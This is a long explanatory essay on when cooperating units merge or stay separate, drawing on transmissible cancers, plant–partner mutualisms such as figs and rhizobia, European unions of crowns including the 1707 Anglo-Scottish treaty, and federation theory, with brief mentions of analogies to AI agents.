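Transmissible cancers come closer to secession because their lineages survive without the body they came from. The biologist Paul Rainey uses them as a borderline case in an argument about new kinds of evolutionary individuals that extends to AI, as described in the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). But unlike their single-celled ancestors, these cancers still need an animal's body to live in, so they have become parasites that live in many animals.

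Some cancers may also develop an organisation of their own. *Principles of cooperation across systems* proposes that, in advanced cancers, selection among clusters of cells could favour clusters whose cells cooperate, for example by attracting blood vessels that the whole cluster can use. Some cells might stop dividing and support others that continue. This is a hypothesis, and in an ordinary cancer such a cluster would still die with its host.

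Animal bodies have existed for more than half a billion years even though their cells defect all the time. In some zoo species, cancer kills more than a fifth of adults, but their offspring still begin without tumours. The dog, devil and clam cancers pose a different danger because each new host receives cells that have already evolved to defect. Dogs have nevertheless lived with their tumour for thousands of years, while devils have declined within decades. A union can therefore survive frequent defection if the defectors leave no successors, and sometimes even if they leave some, provided they do little damage.

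## Why do some partnerships last for millions of years without merging?

Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them have depended on each other for about 80 million years but are still separate organisms. The nitroplast, which has lived inside its alga for a little longer, became part of the cell. Other plants have long-lasting partnerships with moths, fungi and bacteria. Biologists call a partnership that benefits both species a mutualism.

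| Partnership | What the plant gets | What its partner gets | Approximate age (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figs and fig wasps | Pollination | Flowers in which its larvae grow | 80 |
| Yuccas and yucca moths | Pollination | Seeds for its larvae to eat | 40 |
| Legumes and rhizobia | Nitrogen | Carbon compounds and a place to multiply | 60 |
| Plants and mycorrhizal fungi | Phosphorus and other nutrients | Carbohydrates | 400–470 |

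Mycorrhizal fungi live in and around plant roots. Rhizobia are soil bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings on the roots of legumes such as peas and soybeans. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia that the plant can use. This takes a lot of energy, so a strain that fixed less nitrogen could use the energy it saved to multiply. A wasp could likewise save time by laying its eggs without pollinating.

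### How help returns to the helper

Suppose ten unrelated strains of rhizobia each occupy a tenth of a plant's nodules. One strain uses a unit of energy to fix nitrogen, which helps the plant grow and supply five more units of food. If the plant shares the food equally among all its nodules, the strain gets back only half a unit, so it loses by helping. A strain that had the plant to itself would get back all five.

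West and colleagues describe two ways a helper can get back enough of the benefit. One is partner-fidelity feedback, in which the partners' reproduction is tied together, as with *Buchnera* and its aphids, so each gains from the other's success.

The other way is for the host to favour its better partners. It can select them before the partnership begins, which is called partner choice, or give less to bad partners or harm them afterwards, which is called sanctions. Some squid, for example, use glowing bacteria as camouflage and eliminate those that don't glow. Sanctions can maintain cooperation even if the bacteria in a host are unrelated. Jandér and Herre (2016) note that biologists often find sanctions where a host has several partners at once or doesn't inherit them from its parents.

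Legumes often can't recognise unhelpful rhizobia before letting them in, so partner choice isn't enough to explain why rhizobia fix nitrogen. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) used mathematical models to examine two other explanations. One was that a well-fed plant releases more food into the soil, where relatives of the helpful bacteria can use it. The other was that a larger plant can feed its rhizobia better. Neither accounted for nitrogen fixation in the models, so sanctions seemed the more likely explanation.

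### Soybeans without nitrogen

In 2003, researchers in California and Edinburgh published an experiment on sanctions in soybeans. They replaced the air around some of the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which contained so little nitrogen that they estimated fixation fell to about 1% of normal. They used the same bacterial strain throughout, because a strain that fixes nitrogen and one that doesn't could have differed in other ways that affected the result.

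The researchers did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that could hardly fix any nitrogen reproduced about 50% less. Their descendants were also less likely to survive five months in sand.

The plants seem to have reduced the oxygen supply. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules let in less oxygen and contained less of it. A food shortage would have left more oxygen in the nodules, because bacteria with less to burn use less oxygen. A shortage of nitrogen probably didn't limit the bacteria either, since the researchers calculated that fixing nitrogen at even 1% of the normal rate would have let them quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules.

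Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, found that legumes penalize bacteria according to how much nitrogen the bacteria fix. This could be important because a slightly less helpful strain may still gain an advantage if the host responds only to large differences, as Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*

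According to *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, peas sanction whole nodules rather than single bacteria, and only under some conditions. A bacterium that fixes little nitrogen may therefore escape part of the penalty if it shares a nodule with more helpful bacteria. In peas, the bacteria that fix nitrogen lose the ability to reproduce. Only the unspecialised bacteria in the same nodule can return to the soil and multiply, so sanctions must harm those bacteria to affect the next generation.

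The evidence for sanctions is mixed. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* cites several reports, on soybeans and on relatives of alfalfa, in which mutations that stopped nitrogen fixation did not necessarily reduce the bacteria's reproduction in nodules. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* also describes it as unclear whether plants actively penalise bad nodules. But *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* found that nodules that did not fix nitrogen had fewer of the proteins typical of the partnership and showed signs of a defence response, which suggests that the plant does more than withhold food.

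### Figs that drop from the tree

A fig is a hollow cluster of flowers, and a female wasp has to crawl inside to lay her eggs. Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, studied six fig species near the Panama Canal. Two are passively pollinated, which means the figs make so much pollen that departing wasps can hardly avoid carrying it. The other four make much less pollen and are actively pollinated, which means the wasps gather it with their front legs, carry it in special pockets and place it on the flowers of another fig.

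Jandér and Herre produced wasps without pollen by opening nearly ripe figs and removing the male flowers before the female wasps emerged. They put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each test fig. The lack of pollen made no difference to how many offspring a wasp had in the passive species, but it reduced the number in all four active species. These trees dropped more of the unpollinated figs, which killed all the larvae inside, and fewer larvae developed in the unpollinated figs that remained.

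In *Ficus citrifolia*, unpollinated figs were 2.8% as likely to mature as pollinated ones, and those that matured produced 4.9% as many wasps. A wasp without pollen therefore had 0.028 × 0.049, or about 0.14%, as many offspring as a wasp with pollen. In *Ficus popenoei*, a wasp without pollen had 67% as many offspring as one with pollen.

Wasps without pollen also occur in nature, and they were more common where sanctions were weaker. They made up about 5% of the wasps arriving at *F. popenoei* but only about 0.5% at the other three active species. None of the 2,151 wasps from the passive species lacked pollen. The correlation between sanctions and cheating was almost perfect, but it is based on four species. Jandér and Herre didn't know whether the wasps without pollen inherit the trait or benefit from it.

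Sanctions may be even weaker in *F. popenoei* than the experiment suggests. Only about 7% of its wasps have a fig to themselves, compared with 52% in *F. citrifolia*. If a tree keeps or drops each fig as a whole, a wasp without pollen can benefit from the pollen that another wasp brought. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) argue that sanctions in general are most precise when each fig or nodule contains only one partner.

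Trees don't need to detect cheating for sanctions to work. Jandér and Herre suspect that trees put their resources into the figs that yield the most seeds and wasps, much as other plants drop unpollinated flowers. Yuccas, for example, are more likely to drop flowers that received too little pollen or too many moth eggs. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) found that whether a fig drops depends on the number of wasps as well as on pollen.

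Something also has to stop the pollinating wasps from using every flower, because each flower produces either a seed or a wasp. The wasps lay their eggs mostly in the inner flowers and leave the outer ones to become seeds. Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008), in *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism*, attribute part of this pattern to parasitic wasps, which attack from outside the fig and reach larvae in the outer flowers more easily. These parasites may therefore help keep the partnership stable.

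### Trade between roots and fungi

A soybean can starve its rhizobia, but as Discover's *The world's biggest market and it's underground* points out, the rhizobia cannot retaliate. Mycorrhizal fungi are in a stronger position because a plant usually has several fungi on its roots and one fungus can connect to several plants, so each side can favour some partners over others.

In an experiment published in 2011, the biologist Toby Kiers and her colleagues tested whether this happens. Newswise's *Study explores the roots of cooperation between plants and fungi* reports that they grew barrel medic, a small legume, with three related fungi that differed in how cooperative they were. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* specifies that the fungi differed in how much phosphorus they shared. The researchers labelled the plant's carbon with an isotope, a traceable form of the element, and found that more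 of it went to the more helpful fungi. They also used carrot roots growing in dishes, and found that the fungi passed more phosphorus to roots that supplied more carbohydrates.

Other researchers found much less balanced trade when they connected flax and sorghum plants through a shared fungus. The sorghum supplied a lot of carbon and got little back, while the flax supplied little carbon but received up to 94% of the nitrogen and phosphorus the fungus delivered. So although plants and fungi can reward each other, the plant that supplies the most carbon doesn't always get the most nutrients.

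### Why these partners didn't fuse

These four kinds of plant don't normally pass their partners on to their offspring. A soybean seedling picks up rhizobia from the soil, and a young fig wasp leaves the tree she was born on to lay her eggs elsewhere. The next host is usually unrelated to the last one, so a bacterium or wasp gains little when its host has more offspring. Mutations that suit one pair of lineages to each other also have little chance to accumulate, because the pair separates every generation.

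Rhizobia and legumes have outside options as well. Legumes can grow without rhizobia if the soil contains enough nitrogen, and rhizobia can survive in soil. The partners' interests also conflict enough for selection to favour cheats, so West and colleagues say this partnership meets neither condition for a major transition.

A partner may benefit from making it harder for the other to obtain a resource on its own, as Wyatt, Kiers and colleagues (2016) modelled in *Restricting mutualistic partners to enforce trade reliance*. What the first partner offers then becomes more valuable, so it can get better terms. The restricted partner may lose from this, but it may also gain, because the restriction can preserve cooperation that would otherwise collapse.

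Figs and fig wasps have no such alternatives, since neither can reproduce without the other. But the dependence is between species, so a fig tree can use any wasps of the right kind, not only the descendants of one particular wasp. The tree also needs the wasps to leave, because a lineage that stayed on one tree could not carry its pollen to others. Mycorrhizal fungi are likewise valuable to plants partly because their threads reach soil that the roots don't.

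However, two species can go through a major transition without living in the same body. West and colleagues count leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they farm as an example. A young queen takes some of the fungus with her when she leaves to start a colony, so the partners disperse together.

### Inherited partners and dependence

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, tested whether hosts depend more on bacteria they inherit. They collected experiments on 106 partnerships in which researchers had removed helpful bacteria from insects, plants, worms and other hosts. They measured dependence by how much worse the host did without the bacteria, for example in survival, growth or number of offspring.

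Hosts did 52% worse on average after losing bacteria that usually pass from parent to offspring, and 21% worse after losing bacteria they acquire from the environment or from unrelated hosts. The gap was larger for bacteria that provide nutrients, at 61% and 19%. Among the 54 partnerships whose age was known, older ones did not show significantly greater dependence, so time alone doesn't seem to bind partners together.

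There are clear exceptions. The deep-sea giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* acquires its bacteria anew each generation, yet it can't live without them. Aphids inherit the bacterium *Regiella insecticola* but do about as well without it.

Comparisons between species also can't show whether inheritance or dependence came first. Inheritance may lead to dependence, but a host that already depends on a bacterium gains more from passing it on. Fisher and colleagues could include only hosts from which someone had managed to remove the bacteria. They think the missing cases are mostly inherited bacteria on which hosts depend heavily, so the real difference in dependence between inherited and other bacteria may be larger than they measured.

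In *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence*, Chomicki, Kiers and Renner (2020) predict that the level of dependence also affects how a partnership limits cheating. This fits the contrast between *Buchnera*, whose reproduction is tied to its host's, and rhizobia, which face sanctions from their host plants.

### How often do mutualisms break down?

Cheating has turned some mutualists into parasites. Jandér and Herre mention two fig wasp species that descend from active pollinators and still lay their eggs in figs, but no longer pollinate them.

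Such changes seem to be fairly rare. In 2006, the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms reviewed evolutionary family trees for signs that mutualisms had broken down. They found few mutualists that had become parasites, but many kinds of organisms that had abandoned their partners and returned to living independently. Mutualisms may therefore end more often because partners have alternatives than because they cheat.

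Megan Frederickson, another biologist, argued in 2017 against the common view that mutualisms are always close to breaking down. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025), Grasso, Ryan and colleagues tested a similar idea by simulating a plant and a fungus that trade resources. They left out partner choice and other mechanisms that biologists usually consider necessary for stability. The partnership could still last, although in some cases it led to extinction or temporary parasitism. They attribute the stability to feedback on fitness, since a partner that takes too much weakens its own supplier.

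The model implies that a mutualism's age alone is not evidence of sanctions, though one simple model can't show that real plants and fungi manage without choosing their partners. The best evidence for sanctions still comes from experiments such as those on soybeans and figs.

### Lasting cooperation without a merger

Plants and mycorrhizal fungi have cooperated for over 400 million years without merging. Such long partnerships are between species, though, and those between individual organisms can be brief. A fig wasp dies in the fig where she lays her eggs, and a soybean plant and its nodules die within a year.

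This turnover lets a host impose sanctions on one partner without losing everything its partners provide. A soybean that starves one nodule still gets nitrogen from the others, much as a firm can drop one supplier and keep the rest. A soybean with only one nodule would lose its whole supply by starving it. These mutualisms are therefore weak evidence about two parties that have nobody else to deal with.

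The evidence also comes mostly from partnerships that lasted, since a mutualism that collapsed early may have left no trace. Even lasting partnerships have continuing drawbacks. Fig trees lose the figs they drop, and cheating wasps persist anyway. Merging could remove some of these drawbacks, but a fig tree that absorbed its wasps would need another way to get its pollen to other trees.

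## Why did some unions of crowns become one state while others dissolved?

Some of Europe's personal unions, in which kingdoms shared only a monarch, became single states. Others ended through revolt or agreement, or because the crowns passed to different heirs.

| Union | Joined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Castile and Aragon | 1479 | Aragon lost its separate parliaments and most of its own public law in 1707–1716 |
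| Poland and Lithuania | 1386 | One elected monarch and one parliament from 1569 |
| England and Scotland | 1603 | One parliament from 1707 |
| Denmark, Norway and Sweden (the Kalmar Union) | 1397 | Sweden left for good in 1523 |
| Spain and Portugal | 1580 | Portugal revolted in 1640 |
| Britain and Hanover | 1714 | The crowns passed to different heirs in 1837 |
| Sweden and Norway | 1814 | Norway left in 1905 |

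### How marriage joined crowns

Royal families passed on kingdoms much as other families passed on estates, so a marriage between two dynasties could make one child heir to both kingdoms. Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile married in 1469 and ruled both kingdoms from 1479. Ngo compares their marriage with a merger of AI agents.

The families arranging such marriages negotiated at length over dowries, inheritance rights and political obligations, and a dowry could be as large as the yearly cost of an army. As evidence, *A Network of Thrones* (Benzell and Cooke, 2018) cites a study of letters by the Habsburgs, the dynasty that later ruled both Austria and Spain.

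But nobody could plan who would die first. When Isabella died in 1504, Castile passed to their daughter Joanna, while her husband Ferdinand kept Aragon and remarried. In 1509 his new wife had a son, who would have inherited Aragon and ended the union, but the baby died within hours. Both crowns therefore went to Joanna's son Charles.

### Unions of equals

The historian J. H. Elliott described these realms as composite monarchies in a 1992 article, which he later revised for his book *España, Europa y el mundo de ultramar (1500-1800)*. He borrowed a distinction between two kinds of union from the seventeenth-century Spanish jurist Juan de Solórzano Pereira. In an accessory union, one realm becomes legally part of another, and its people have the same rights and laws. England absorbed Wales this way in 1536 and 1543. In a union of equals, each realm keeps its own laws and privileges, and the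 monarch has to govern it as if he were king of that realm alone. Most of the Spanish monarchy's European territories, including Aragon, Catalonia, Sicily and Naples, were united in this second way.

A union of equals was usually the safer choice for a monarch. Occupying a kingdom was expensive, as the English found in Ireland, and could turn the inhabitants against the union. A promise to respect local laws made a foreign king easier to accept. Elliott describes the result as a pact between the crown and each province's ruling class. Local nobles got offices, favours and a good deal of self-government, so they had little reason to question the union.

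The pact had weaknesses. A king could live in only one of his realms, and a viceroy was a poor substitute in societies where personal access to the monarch mattered much. The parliaments of Aragon, Catalonia and Valencia could resist the king's demands for taxes better than Castile's could, so he turned to Castile more and more often, and Castilians resented paying more than the others. He also summoned the other three parliaments less often, and people in those realms feared that he was quietly undermining their constitutions.

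Elliott mentions that another historian, John Morrill, finds the term "composite monarchy" too stable and prefers "dynastic agglomerate".

### When the heirs run out

A personal union lasts only as long as both realms accept the same heir. When William IV of Britain and Hanover died in 1837, his niece Victoria inherited the British crown. Hanover's succession rules put every man in the dynasty ahead of any woman, so its crown went to her uncle, Ernest Augustus. The two countries had separate governments, and neither tried to change its rules to keep the union.

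In Poland and Lithuania, the prospect of a similar break led to a closer union. The dynasty that linked them was about to end because Sigismund II Augustus had no children. Both countries had reason to expect a split, since two brothers had ruled them separately from 1492 to 1501. Lithuania also needed help against Russia, which had captured Polotsk in 1563. In 1569, at Lublin, the two countries agreed to elect every future monarch together and to share a parliament. Each kept its own army, treasury and laws.

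The king pressed the Lithuanians hard to accept. When their leading nobles walked out of the talks, he transferred large parts of Lithuania, mostly in what is now Ukraine, to Poland. The nobles then returned and accepted the best terms they could get. Elliott nevertheless credits the new state with broad consensus among its nobles, which helped it survive the religious divisions of the time. It lasted until Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing it among themselves in 1795.

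When two countries share a childless monarch, they have to decide whether to stay together, and either outcome is possible. Hanover and Britain had little to lose by separating, while Lithuania risked facing Russia alone if it split from Poland. England and Scotland faced the same decision after 1700, and their negotiations are much better documented.

### The bargain of 1707

Queen Anne ruled England and Scotland and had no living heir. In 1701 the English Parliament settled its crown on Sophia of Hanover, a Protestant descendant of James VI and I, the first king to rule both countries. The Scottish Parliament was angry that nobody had consulted it, according to Scottish Archives for Schools, and passed two acts in reply. One gave it a say over war and peace after Anne's death. The other, the Act of Security, let it choose a different Protestant successor unless Scotland first got guarantees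 for its government, religion and trade.

This gave Scotland a credible outside option and alarmed English ministers. England was at war with France, which supported the exiled Catholic branch of the royal family, and a separate Scottish king might side with France.

The English Parliament responded by threatening Scotland with penalties for separation. UK Parliament's *Westminster passes the Alien Act 1705* describes how leading Whigs proposed two bills, one offering negotiations and the other making a threat. Unless Scotland agreed to negotiate a union and accepted the Hanoverian succession by 25 December 1705, England would ban imports of Scotland's staple products. Scots would also lose their rights as Englishmen under English law, which would endanger any property they owned in England. That September the Scottish Parliament agreed to negotiate, and England repealed the act before the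 ban took effect.

Scotland was in a poor position to resist a trade ban. The Company of Scotland had tried to found a trading colony at Darien, in Panama, and many Scots lost their investments when it failed. In *The Scottish Parliament*, Brown, Mann and Tanner list resentment over Darien among the reasons earlier talks failed in 1703. By 1706, however, the losses had also made compensation attractive.

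The negotiators agreed on 25 articles. Scotland would give up its parliament and accept the Hanoverian succession, and Scots could trade freely with England and its colonies. The English had insisted on a single parliament instead of a federal union in which Scotland would keep its own.

*The Treaty (or Act) of Union, 1707* gave Scotland 45 seats in the House of Commons and 16 in the House of Lords. England and Wales had 513 seats in the Commons, so Scotland would have about 8% of the total. That share was low relative to its population, roughly a sixth of the island's, but high relative to its land tax. Whenever England raised £1,997,763 from this tax, Scotland would pay £48,000, or about 2.3% of the combined sum. Scotland's parliament had about 230 members, most of whom would lose their seats.

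Scots would also start paying English customs and excise duties, part of which would go towards debts that England had run up before the union. England therefore compensated Scotland in advance with £398,085 10s, called the Equivalent. This was more than eight years' worth of Scotland's full land tax quota. According to Scottish Archives for Schools, the money went to Darien investors and to officials and soldiers with unpaid salaries.

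Macinnes (1989), in *Treaty of Union*, built a database of all 30 recorded votes in the Scottish Parliament's last session. The margins varied a great deal by subject:

| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Union in principle | 116 | 83 |
| Hanoverian succession | 116 | 57 |
| A single parliament | 113 | 83 |
| Free trade | 154 | 19 |
| The Equivalent (first vote) | 121 | 50 |
| Security for the Presbyterian church | 113 | 38 |

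Many members who opposed the union itself still supported free trade. Giving up the parliament was much more divisive. The opposition passed only one amendment, on the salt tax, by 93 votes to 92.

In January 1707, 110 members voted to ratify the treaty. Macinnes's table lists 89 votes against, but ScotlandsPlaces reports 17 fewer opposing votes than in the first vote, which would make the total 66. The lower figure fits better with Macinnes's own finding that 19 opponents, supporters of the exiled royal family, did not vote against ratification.

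### Did England buy the votes?

The union was unpopular outside parliament. Fifteen of the 33 shires and 21 of the 67 royal burghs (towns with trading privileges from the crown) sent petitions against it, and none sent one in favour. Macinnes found no member who noticeably changed how he voted after receiving a petition from his own constituency.

Many members had something to gain. The English treasury secretly sent £20,000 before the session, supposedly for unpaid salaries. More than half went to the Duke of Queensberry, the queen's representative, who had no vote but used some of the money to pay spies and agitators. An anonymous letter of December 1706, reproduced by Scottish Archives for Schools, claims that over seventy of those who approved the first article had government posts or pensions. The writer also expected much of the Equivalent to go to members, because some had invested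 in the Darien company and the government owed money to others.

But Macinnes thinks the £20,000 did more to keep existing supporters loyal than to win over opponents. He also identified 39 members who voted consistently for union in more than twenty divisions without any reward he could trace. They may have received promises or payments that left no record, so this does not prove they acted on principle. Brown and colleagues accept that self-interest, corruption and English bullying all played a part, but argue that there was also a determined group of unionists who wanted to protect the Protestant religion, the political settlement of 1689 and Scotland's future prosperity.

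The inducements worked together. The Alien Act made refusal worse for the whole country, free trade offered merchants and landowners a future gain, and the Equivalent gave some of the people voting an immediate one.

### Promises to the church and the courts

Scotland's negotiators had no authority to discuss changes to its Presbyterian church. The Scottish Parliament protected the church in a separate act, which the *Union with England Act 1707* includes as a "fundamentall and essentiall Condition" of the union. Every future monarch had to swear to uphold it. The treaty also kept Scotland's highest courts and barred the courts in Westminster Hall from reviewing their decisions. Laws on private matters such as property could change only for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland. Nobles kept their hereditary offices and private courts as property.

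But it was unclear who would enforce these promises, because both parliaments that made them ceased to exist in 1707. Their successor had a large English majority, and several articles expressly allowed it to make changes.

The British Parliament soon tested the limits of the union treaty. In 1712 it restored landowners' right to choose parish ministers, which many Presbyterians considered a breach of the treaty. In 1713 a dispute over a malt tax led the Earl of Seafield, by then also Earl of Findlater, to propose a motion in the House of Lords to dissolve the union. The motion lost by four votes. Seven years earlier, Seafield had presented the Scottish copy of the articles of union to Queen Anne, as UK Parliament's *The Articles, constitution and trade* describes.

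After a 1745 rising in support of the exiled royal family, Parliament abolished most of the Scottish nobles' private courts, though it compensated the nobles. Scotland's church and separate legal system survived, even though Scots had no parliament of their own to defend them. Abolishing either would have angered almost everyone of influence in Scotland, and England would have gained little.

### The Union of Arms

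Eighty years earlier, Spain had tried to share its military burdens among its realms without offering them much in return. Castile supplied most of the money for the monarchy's wars. In 1626 the Count-Duke of Olivares, Philip IV's chief minister, announced the Union of Arms, a common reserve of 140,000 men. Each realm would supply a fixed number, including 44,000 from Castile and its American colonies and 16,000 each from Catalonia and Portugal. If one realm was attacked, the others would help defend it.

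Olivares had a reasonable case, since Castile was running out of money and all the realms relied on its protection. But the Catalan parliament refused, because the Catalans thought his figure was far too high for their population and their laws limited the king's power to make them fight abroad. They also had reason to suspect a larger plan. In a secret memorandum of 1624, Olivares had urged the king to bring all his Spanish realms under the laws of Castile, although he also wanted to open more royal offices to people from outside Castile.

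The dispute turned into open revolt after war with France began in 1635. Olivares stationed an army in Catalonia and lodged the soldiers in people's houses at the householders' expense. Peasants rose against the soldiers in the spring of 1640, and rebels killed the viceroy in June. Olivares then called on Portuguese nobles to help put down the revolt. In December a group of them instead seized the palace in Lisbon and proclaimed the Duke of Braganza king.

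Portugal joined Spain in 1580, when Philip II backed his claim to its vacant throne with an army. In 1581 he promised that Portugal would keep its laws and that Portuguese people would hold its offices. By 1640, many Portuguese thought his grandson's government had broken those promises. They were paying new taxes, and Spain's Dutch enemies had seized part of Portuguese Brazil.

Catalonia and Portugal had similar complaints, but only Portugal left the Spanish monarchy for good. The Catalans had no royal family of their own and accepted the king of France as their ruler. They came to resent French troops as much as Spanish ones, and Barcelona surrendered to Philip IV in 1652. Portugal had a native duke with a claim to the throne, an overseas empire to help pay for the war, and later an alliance with England. Spain recognised its independence in 1668.

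The 1707 treaty offered the smaller partner more than Olivares's plan had. Scots gained access to England's colonies, paid only a small fixed share of the land tax and were compensated for taking on part of England's debts. Olivares asked the Catalans and Portuguese for larger military contributions, while Spanish America remained legally part of Castile. Scotland's parliament could also reject the treaty, so England had to offer terms that a majority there would accept.

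England and Scotland had a crisis at the same time as Spain, when Charles I tried to impose a new prayer book on the Scottish church. The Scots rebelled in 1638 and invaded England in 1640. If their union had ended then, it would now look much like Portugal's with Spain.

### Taxes, guarantees and trade

Heavy wartime demands also helped break up the Kalmar Union. Its king, Eric of Pomerania, fought long wars in northern Germany that damaged Sweden's trade, and he appointed Danes and Germans to run Swedish castles. Miners and peasants revolted in 1434, and many nobles joined them. The union revived several times, but in 1520 Christian II executed over eighty of his Swedish opponents in Stockholm. Sweden left for good three years later under a native king, Gustav Vasa. Norway, whose nobility was weaker, stayed with Denmark until 1814.

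But Norway's union with Sweden ended without a comparable burden. Norway had its own constitution, parliament and army, and it objected mainly to Sweden running the foreign policy of both countries. The Norwegian parliament voted to set up a separate consular service to represent its merchants and sailors abroad, but the king refused to approve it. On 7 June 1905 the parliament declared the union over. In a referendum that August, 368,208 men voted for ending the union and 184 against, and Sweden accepted the separation.

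Norway had stronger guarantees than any other junior partner in the table, yet it left. Guarantees can make a union more acceptable, but they may also preserve the institutions a country needs to run itself. The Norwegian parliament could declare independence and continue governing without a break. The Scottish guarantees after 1707 covered courts, churches and towns, none of which could claim to speak for the whole country on whether to leave.

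Scotland regained a parliament in 1999, and its government held a referendum on independence in 2014, in which 55% voted to stay in the union. The day before the vote, the historian Natalia Nowakowska suggested in *Composite Monarchies* that British politicians should read Elliott's article.

Poland and Lithuania are a partial exception, because Lithuania kept its own army and treasury but never left permanently. But the two countries shared a parliament, and Lithuania needed Polish help against Russia for most of the union's history.

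A common market seems to be less important. Castile and Aragon still had customs posts on their shared border more than two centuries after Ferdinand and Isabella married. Sweden and Norway traded many goods freely until Sweden ended the arrangement in 1897. This removed one reason to stay together, but Norwegians were already demanding their own consuls. Elliott thinks economic benefits helped make Scots more loyal to Britain during the eighteenth century. If so, free trade there did more to strengthen an existing union than to hold it together from the start.

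A ruler could also unify his crowns by force instead of offering better terms. Aragon, Catalonia and Valencia lost their parliaments because they had supported the losing side in the War of the Spanish Succession. Philip V abolished the laws of Aragon and Valencia in June 1707, a month after the Scottish treaty took effect, and imposed a new government on Catalonia in 1716. Spain and Britain both became more unified, but the people of Aragon had no vote on the terms.

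### Too few cases

Seven unions are not enough to separate four explanations, especially when several causes were present at once. In 1640 Portugal had new taxes, broken promises, a foreign war and a claimant to the throne, so it's impossible to tell which of these were necessary for its revolt. The cases also affected each other. The Catalan revolt gave the Portuguese their opportunity, and the War of the Spanish Succession put pressure on both Scotland and Aragon.

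These cases are also an unusual selection. Elliott cites an estimate that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Most of those that disappeared were small, and larger neighbours absorbed many of them without a famous treaty. Still, even a few cases can disprove simple rules. Lublin shows that a union need not end because its monarch is childless, and Norway shows that strong guarantees may not save one. Castile and Aragon show that a union can last for centuries without a common market.

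### Royal families and war

Larger samples exist for the related question of whether family ties between monarchs prevented war. Benzell and Cooke studied 865 pairs of Christian European monarchies between 1495 and 1918. Simply comparing related and unrelated rulers would be misleading because kings often arranged marriages with the neighbours they most expected to fight. A marriage might make war less likely, but the pair might still fight more than average. A simple comparison in the 2018 draft indeed found no consistent link between living family ties and war.

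Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at deaths. If a princess who linked two rulers died of illness or in childbirth, their tie weakened for reasons unrelated to politics. They measured closeness as one divided by the number of family links between the rulers. Two kings whose children are married to each other are three links apart, so their closeness is 1/3. If that marriage is their only connection and one of the couple dies, their closeness falls to 0.

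The published version of *Family ties* (American Economic Association, 2021) found that losing such a connection raised the chance of war in a given year by 9.5 percentage points, a large increase given that the average pair was at war in only 4% of years. The draft found that the increase lasted about a decade. The risk of war did not rise when a ruler lost a close relative who was not an important link to the other ruler, which suggests that the lost connection mattered more than grief or disruption at court.

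These results don't directly explain why unions of crowns lasted or ended. Of 92,340 pair-years, Benzell and Cooke left out the 3,906 in which one person ruled both countries, because a monarch can't go to war with himself. But the results support a complaint that the Dutch scholar Erasmus made in 1516, that a peace based on marriage ends when one of the couple dies. He also thought royal marriages caused wars in the long run, because they gave more people a claim to each throne. The draft's support for this is weak, because although rulers who shared a grandparent were at war about 2.3 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, the difference was not statistically significant.

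Benzell and Cooke also estimate that growing family ties explain nearly half of the decline in war after 1800. This is harder to accept, because monarchs were losing power during that time. The draft cites an index in which 11 of 16 monarchs had unlimited authority in 1816, but only two did by 1900. The First World War also began in a decade when more than 95% of pairs of monarchs had a living family tie. The German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were related by marriage, exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky" in the last days before their countries went to war.

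## Does an outside threat make states federate and stay federated?

A royal marriage could join two kingdoms even if neither government had asked for a union. Most federations form only if each government agrees to give up some of its power.

In his 1964 book *Federalism*, the American political scientist William Riker described federation as a bargain among politicians. *Federations and the Theoretical Problem* quotes his description of it as the main alternative to empire for bringing large areas under one government. In his account, the politicians who offer the bargain want to expand their territory without conquest, usually to meet a military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own. Those who accept give up some independence because they want protection or a share in what the larger state might gain.

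Riker examined 18 existing federations and nine failed ones, and concluded that no federation forms unless both conditions hold. He didn't claim that every threat produces a federation. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, credits him with introducing testable generalisations to the study of federalism. Political scientists have been testing this one since he proposed it.

### Philadelphia and Bern

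The United States in 1787 fits Riker's account well. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but couldn't make them pay. It could tax imports only if every state agreed, and Rhode Island blocked one such tax in 1782 and New York another in 1786. Meanwhile Britain still occupied forts on American soil, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade, and armed farmers in Massachusetts had rebelled over taxes and debts. The new constitution let Congress tax people directly and raise an army. The first nine *Federalist* papers, newspaper essays defending it, dealt mainly with war, foreign affairs and internal order.

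Opponents doubted there was an emergency. One, writing as "Centinel", blamed the country's difficulties on the cost of the war with Britain and on excessive imports, not on a weak Congress. Another, "Brutus", warned that a government with such powers could abolish the states.

The constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, so a single state could no longer block it. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Its convention then ratified by 34 votes to 32. Like Scotland in 1705, Rhode Island was under pressure from its future partners as well as from foreign powers.

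Switzerland had been a defensive league since 1291, when three Alpine communities joined against the Habsburgs. It became a federation in 1848, when it faced threats from both inside and outside the country. Seven Catholic cantons had formed a separate alliance, the Sonderbund, and lost a short civil war to the other cantons. Switzerland's neighbours included monarchies that disliked its liberals. The new federal government took responsibility for the country's security.

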